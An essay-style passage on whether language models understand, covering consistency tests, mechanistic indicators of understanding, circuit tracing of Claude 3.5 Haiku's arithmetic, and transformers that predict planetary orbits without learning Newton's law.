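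DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 23.5% of the examples, but its judgments of examples it had produced itself were almost always consistent. It may have had a stable but slightly wrong idea of some concepts, or its own examples may have been easier to classify. The results also varied by subject. Gemini-2.0 failed every game-theory writing task, while Claude-3.5 made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases. "It understands" may therefore describe a model well in one subject and poorly in another.

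The figures have several weaknesses as evidence about understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that the tasks were too hard by showing mistakes that a person wouldn't make, but these examples don't show how often people who can define a concept fail the same tasks. Tokens don't display the sounds that haiku and slant rhymes depend on, just as they don't display the letters in "strawberry". Some writing tasks also imposed unrelated conditions, such as avoiding adverbs, so a model could perhaps fail without misunderstanding the concept. A definition alone might also be too easy a test, but adding a requirement to classify examples correctly improved the models' later performance only modestly.

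In a further experiment, models wrote and answered new questions related to an exam question they had got right. They then graded their answers, along with versions containing a deliberate error. About 31% of the time, a model marked its own answer wrong or the altered version right. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But when someone notices and corrects a slip in her own arithmetic, we would usually take that as a sign of understanding.

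All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have released several generations since. OpenAI's o3-mini, which took only the consistency and grading tests, was already inconsistent about only 1.5% of its own examples. The study's method is still useful, but we can't use its error rates to judge how well the assumption of understanding fits a model released in 2026.

### What "it understands" predicts

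If a model answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly, we can expect it to answer about 95% of other questions from the same source correctly. We can't infer anything more from this score alone, such as whether the model could fix a haiku with one syllable too many or notice that the last line of its own haiku was too long.

On an interpretivist view, when we say that the model understands haiku, we predict that it can do these things even if the exam never tested them. We also predict that its mistakes will be consistent with each other. A model that believed the middle line had eight syllables would write haiku with eight, approve of other people's haiku with eight, and "correct" those with seven. If we then told it the right number, all these mistakes should disappear for the rest of the conversation.

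## Can what is found inside a model show that it understands?

Block's look-up machine would discuss and correct haiku by finding every reply in a table, and no test of its replies would distinguish it from a person who understands haiku. Anyone who denies that the machine understands haiku must therefore think that understanding depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

Looking inside a language model also has a practical use, because its exam marks are ambiguous. Its training data may have contained the questions or others like them. If researchers knew how the model produced its answers, they would have evidence about how it would handle questions it hasn't been tested on.

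To decide what to look for in a model, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from an idea common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then sort the structures that researchers have found in networks by what those structures connect. They use "deflationary" for their opponents' claim that models only match surface patterns of words, which is not Egan's view.

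### Concepts, facts and principles

Conceptual understanding, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, connects different descriptions or appearances of one thing. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to the bridge's name, indirect descriptions of it, text in several languages and pictures. It activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, which is a reason to label it "Golden Gate Bridge" rather than "famous landmark". Another feature responds to words for eyes, the colon in a typed smiley face and lines of code that draw eyes.

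State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. A transformer stores many of these facts in the layers between its attention operations. In the simplest case, one unit stands for the bridge and another for being in San Francisco, and a large weight between them makes the first activate the second. Real features usually involve many units, but multiplying by the weights can link one direction in the activations to another in the same way.

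For facts that change while a model is working, Beckmann and Queloz use the example of the Othello network, citing Li and colleagues' comparison of its two versions. For each square, Li and colleagues measured how much altering its encoded state lowered the probability of the network's preferred move. In the version trained on random legal moves, only the squares that made the move legal mattered much. In the version trained on championship games, squares far from the move mattered too. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the network treats the board as a connected system. The result may show less than that, since strong players' moves depend on distant squares, and the network could have learned many separate patterns from those moves.

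Principled understanding replaces many separate cases with a rule that covers them all. The best example is the network that adds modulo 113, which memorised sums before it learned to calculate them. Researchers have also found a simpler general procedure, the induction head, which continues repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions Michael Jordan and later contains "Michael" again. One attention operation has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". A later operation searches for a word with that mark and makes "Jordan" more probable. The procedure isn't tied to particular words and works equally well for a string of random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as grasping a principle, because it connects no facts.

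These procedures form during training and then stay fixed. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish such "crystallized" understanding from a "fluid" kind, the ability to discover an unfamiliar rule while solving a problem. They report that language models usually do this poorly, and cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Later models have scored highly on the first version of these puzzles, but a high score alone doesn't show whether a model inferred each rule from the examples or recognised a type of puzzle from its training.

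Beckmann and Queloz arrange the three kinds of understanding in tiers, with principles at the top. This ranking works better for what a system has learned about one subject than for whole systems. The modulo-113 network has learned a principle but hardly any facts, whereas a large model may have learned thousands of facts about medieval France without any principle that connects them.

### Several mechanisms for one answer

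Beckmann and Queloz add a caveat that affects all three tiers: a model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side and vary greatly in quality. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, including football, while the name "Michael Jordan" promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

Mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument regardless of its content. But models are less likely to accept the argument "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument that apples are fruits. The implausible premises activate other mechanisms, which outweigh the logical circuit's effect. So finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't show that the mechanism produced a particular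 answer.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can separate the better mechanisms from the worse ones. Merullo and colleagues measured how much a model's average error grows when its weights change slightly. Weights that the model uses for many inputs affect this average more than weights it uses for only a few. Removing the parts with small effects suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text.

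Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but they think people, unlike models, can override a shortcut and tend to look for a few principles that explain many things. They conclude that a model's successes don't justify the trust we would give a person with the same record. This is a sensible warning about a model as a whole. For a single task, though, researchers could test how often the better mechanism, rather than a shortcut, determines the model's output.

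### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they built a replacement model whose 30 million features approximate part of Haiku's processing and are easier to label than Haiku's own units. For each prompt, they graphed how these features affected one another and the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku and tested it by changing features in Haiku itself.

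To label the features involved in addition, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two routes working in parallel:

- **Rough size:** A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

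The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95. Since 95 is closer, the two routes together favour it. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a mechanism from the same research that gives the last two digits, so this description is simplified.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how Haiku produced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. In this case, the steps Haiku described were not the ones it took. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a separate process.

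Haiku's reply is false as a report of its own processing, but it correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95. Failing to understand how one adds is different from failing to understand addition. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend's voice without being able to say how.

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In one example, Haiku was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely, but they also feed into the multiplication that gives 27.

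On a tiered view, Haiku has part of a principle. Any number ending in 6 plus any number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, and Haiku applies this rule in citations as well as exercises. But it seems to have memorised the table of single digits, as many people do, and the other route only estimates the sum. Beckmann and Queloz describe the combination as a "bag of tricks", so they would probably place it between a heuristic and a grasp of addition.

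Ability-based views of understanding are easier to satisfy. Beckmann and Queloz cite the philosophers Alison Hills and Henk de Regt for the idea that understanding lets someone cope with new situations and work out what would happen if things were different. On this view, an unusual way of adding counts against Haiku only if it leads to failures. Its success with citations counts in its favour. So does its explanation of the school method, provided that it can use that method, for example to find the mistake of a pupil who forgot to carry the 1 and wrote 85.

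Egan's account is about representation, but a follower could treat "Haiku understands addition" as a gloss too. The two routes explain Haiku's answer, and the gloss helps us predict what else Haiku can do, such as whether it can continue a column of costs. But the gloss is misleading if it makes us expect Haiku to report its own steps accurately. On this view, there is nothing further to discover about whether Haiku really understands.

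All three verdicts depend on a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Their experiments are good evidence that Haiku can add in this way, but not that it always does.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, ignoring the planets' slight pull on one another. They turned the positions of the planets and suns at regular intervals into tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

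Good predictions don't require Newton's theory. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' paths by describing them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with the law

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had got as far as Newton. They chose not to look for the law in its activations, because a probe may find several descriptions of the planets there without showing which one the network uses. Instead, they gave the network a few examples of a new task and examined how it generalised.

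In Newton's theory, a system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine how they will move. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets in which the correct answer depended only on the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had organised its predictions around the state, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

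A more direct test used the force itself. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. On Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas didn't contain the distance at all. One of them was

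F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it analysed the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state, so the search itself didn't cause the strange results. But a search for formulas always returns one, even when none fits well. The results are therefore better evidence that the network's predictions followed no simple law than that the network had learned five different laws.

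Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's coordinates and ten true values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. Such models can state Newton's law, so the trial suggests that a model can state a law without recognising where it applies. The trial covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released newer models.

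Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit network's failure to its design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and each token started with a random vector, so nothing indicated which tokens stood for neighbouring places. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, let alone forces. They acknowledge that the network might encode the map non-linearly, which its accurate predictions make plausible.

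When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. They then limited how far back the network could look. For a short interval Δt, Newton's theory gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r(t) is now the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration due to the sun's pull. A network that receives a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. If it receives only the last two positions, it has to work out something like a(t). Liu and colleagues report that the shorter window led the network to represent forces.

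Their result also shows how Vafa and colleagues' tests could be too harsh. An ellipse, together with the planet's place on it and the timing of its motion, contains much of the information in the Newtonian state. A network that had learned about ellipses might still fail to predict forces, because a few examples weren't enough for it to learn to translate one description into the other. The tests show that the original network hadn't organised its knowledge in Newton's terms, but they don't show that it had learned nothing general about orbits.

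On a tiered view, that network may track a changing state of affairs, but it lacks a principled understanding of gravity. An ability-based view agrees, because the network can't identify the force acting on a planet or how a heavier sun would change it, though it may still understand to some extent how planets move. A follower of Egan would reject the gloss "it has learned Newton's law" because it leads us to expect correct forces, and would accept "it continues orbits" instead. These views agree about the orbit network, though they differ about Haiku, because the network lacks both the principle and the ability.

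Vafa and colleagues found more mixed evidence in Othello. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks seem to have kept only as much of the board as they needed to predict moves. Yet a transformer that had first learned to predict moves could judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that learned that task from scratch.

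### Could any internal finding be enough?

Searle would not accept any of these discoveries as evidence of understanding, because even a full account of the rules that the man in the Chinese room follows would describe only how he handles symbols. Beckmann and Queloz claim that models contain structures "functionally analogous" to parts of human understanding. This is weaker than the claim Searle denies, because it doesn't imply that models consciously grasp anything. If understanding requires consciousness, even a diagram of a person's neurons wouldn't show that she understands without a theory connecting the diagram to experience. Searle's objection therefore limits what the findings show, but "understand" still has a meaningful functional sense.

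Beckmann and Queloz discuss another objection. A climate model can produce jet streams even if its programmers never gave it a variable for them, and a classifier could detect the jet streams in the model's numbers. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so, according to the objection, a similar finding gives us no reason to say that the Othello network understands the board.

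Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that altering the encoded board changes the network's moves. Linear probes show that the encoding is simple, which isn't the same as understanding. The layout is weaker evidence still, because Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the network uses it, and Li and colleagues found a fainter layout in probes trained on random projections of the moves. The interventions are the strongest evidence of the three, but a climate model might pass the same test, since moving its jet stream would change the paths of its storms.

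A better reply would point to how many different ways a system uses its information. The climate model uses its jet streams only to calculate what the air will do next, whereas Haiku uses one fact about last digits in exercises, citations and tables. This reply relies on the model's abilities as well as its internal structure, so it supports an ability-based view at least as much as a tiered one.

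Another objection is that a circuit is only part of a model, while understanding belongs to the whole. The drowned-out logical circuit shows that this is a real problem. Finding a mechanism inside a model therefore can't establish understanding on its own, since we also need to know that the mechanism usually controls the relevant behaviour. An internal finding can more easily count against understanding. If researchers found that a model took every exam answer from a memorised list, its marks would no longer be evidence that it understood the subject.

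### Understanding without a world, and by degrees

Understanding some subjects doesn't seem to require representing the world. Someone can understand chess or modular arithmetic without applying it to anything outside the game or the numbers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also allows that understanding need not be directed at the world.

This is harder to say about rain. If a model's states track only how people talk about rain, we would naturally conclude that it understands the talk and not the weather. A defender of ability-based views could ask what the model lacks if it also gives reliable advice about wet roads, unfamiliar roofs and next week's picnic. The best explanation of such a wide range of successes would probably be that its states track the weather, at least indirectly. The model's competence would then be our evidence that it understands, and its representations would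 explain that competence. Block's machine would in principle have the competence without the representations, but no real model could store its lookup table.

Results so far don't fit a simple yes or no. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews studies in which models solve tasks once thought to require humanlike cognition, along with failures that reveal differences from human thinking. A graded notion of understanding can account for both, but a single scale would lose much of the information. It would have to rank Haiku's addition against the orbit network's predictions, although Haiku's strength is using sums in many settings and the orbit network's is precision at one task.

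Describing what a model can do, in which settings, by what mechanism and where it fails is more informative than saying whether it understands. For example, Haiku can add two-digit numbers in several kinds of text by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, but it wrongly describes its method as the one taught in school. People still need a yes or no when they make decisions, and the right threshold depends on the decision. A teacher who wants Haiku to check totals mainly needs to know how often it adds correctly. If she wants it to mark her pupils' working, she needs evidence that it can follow the school method.
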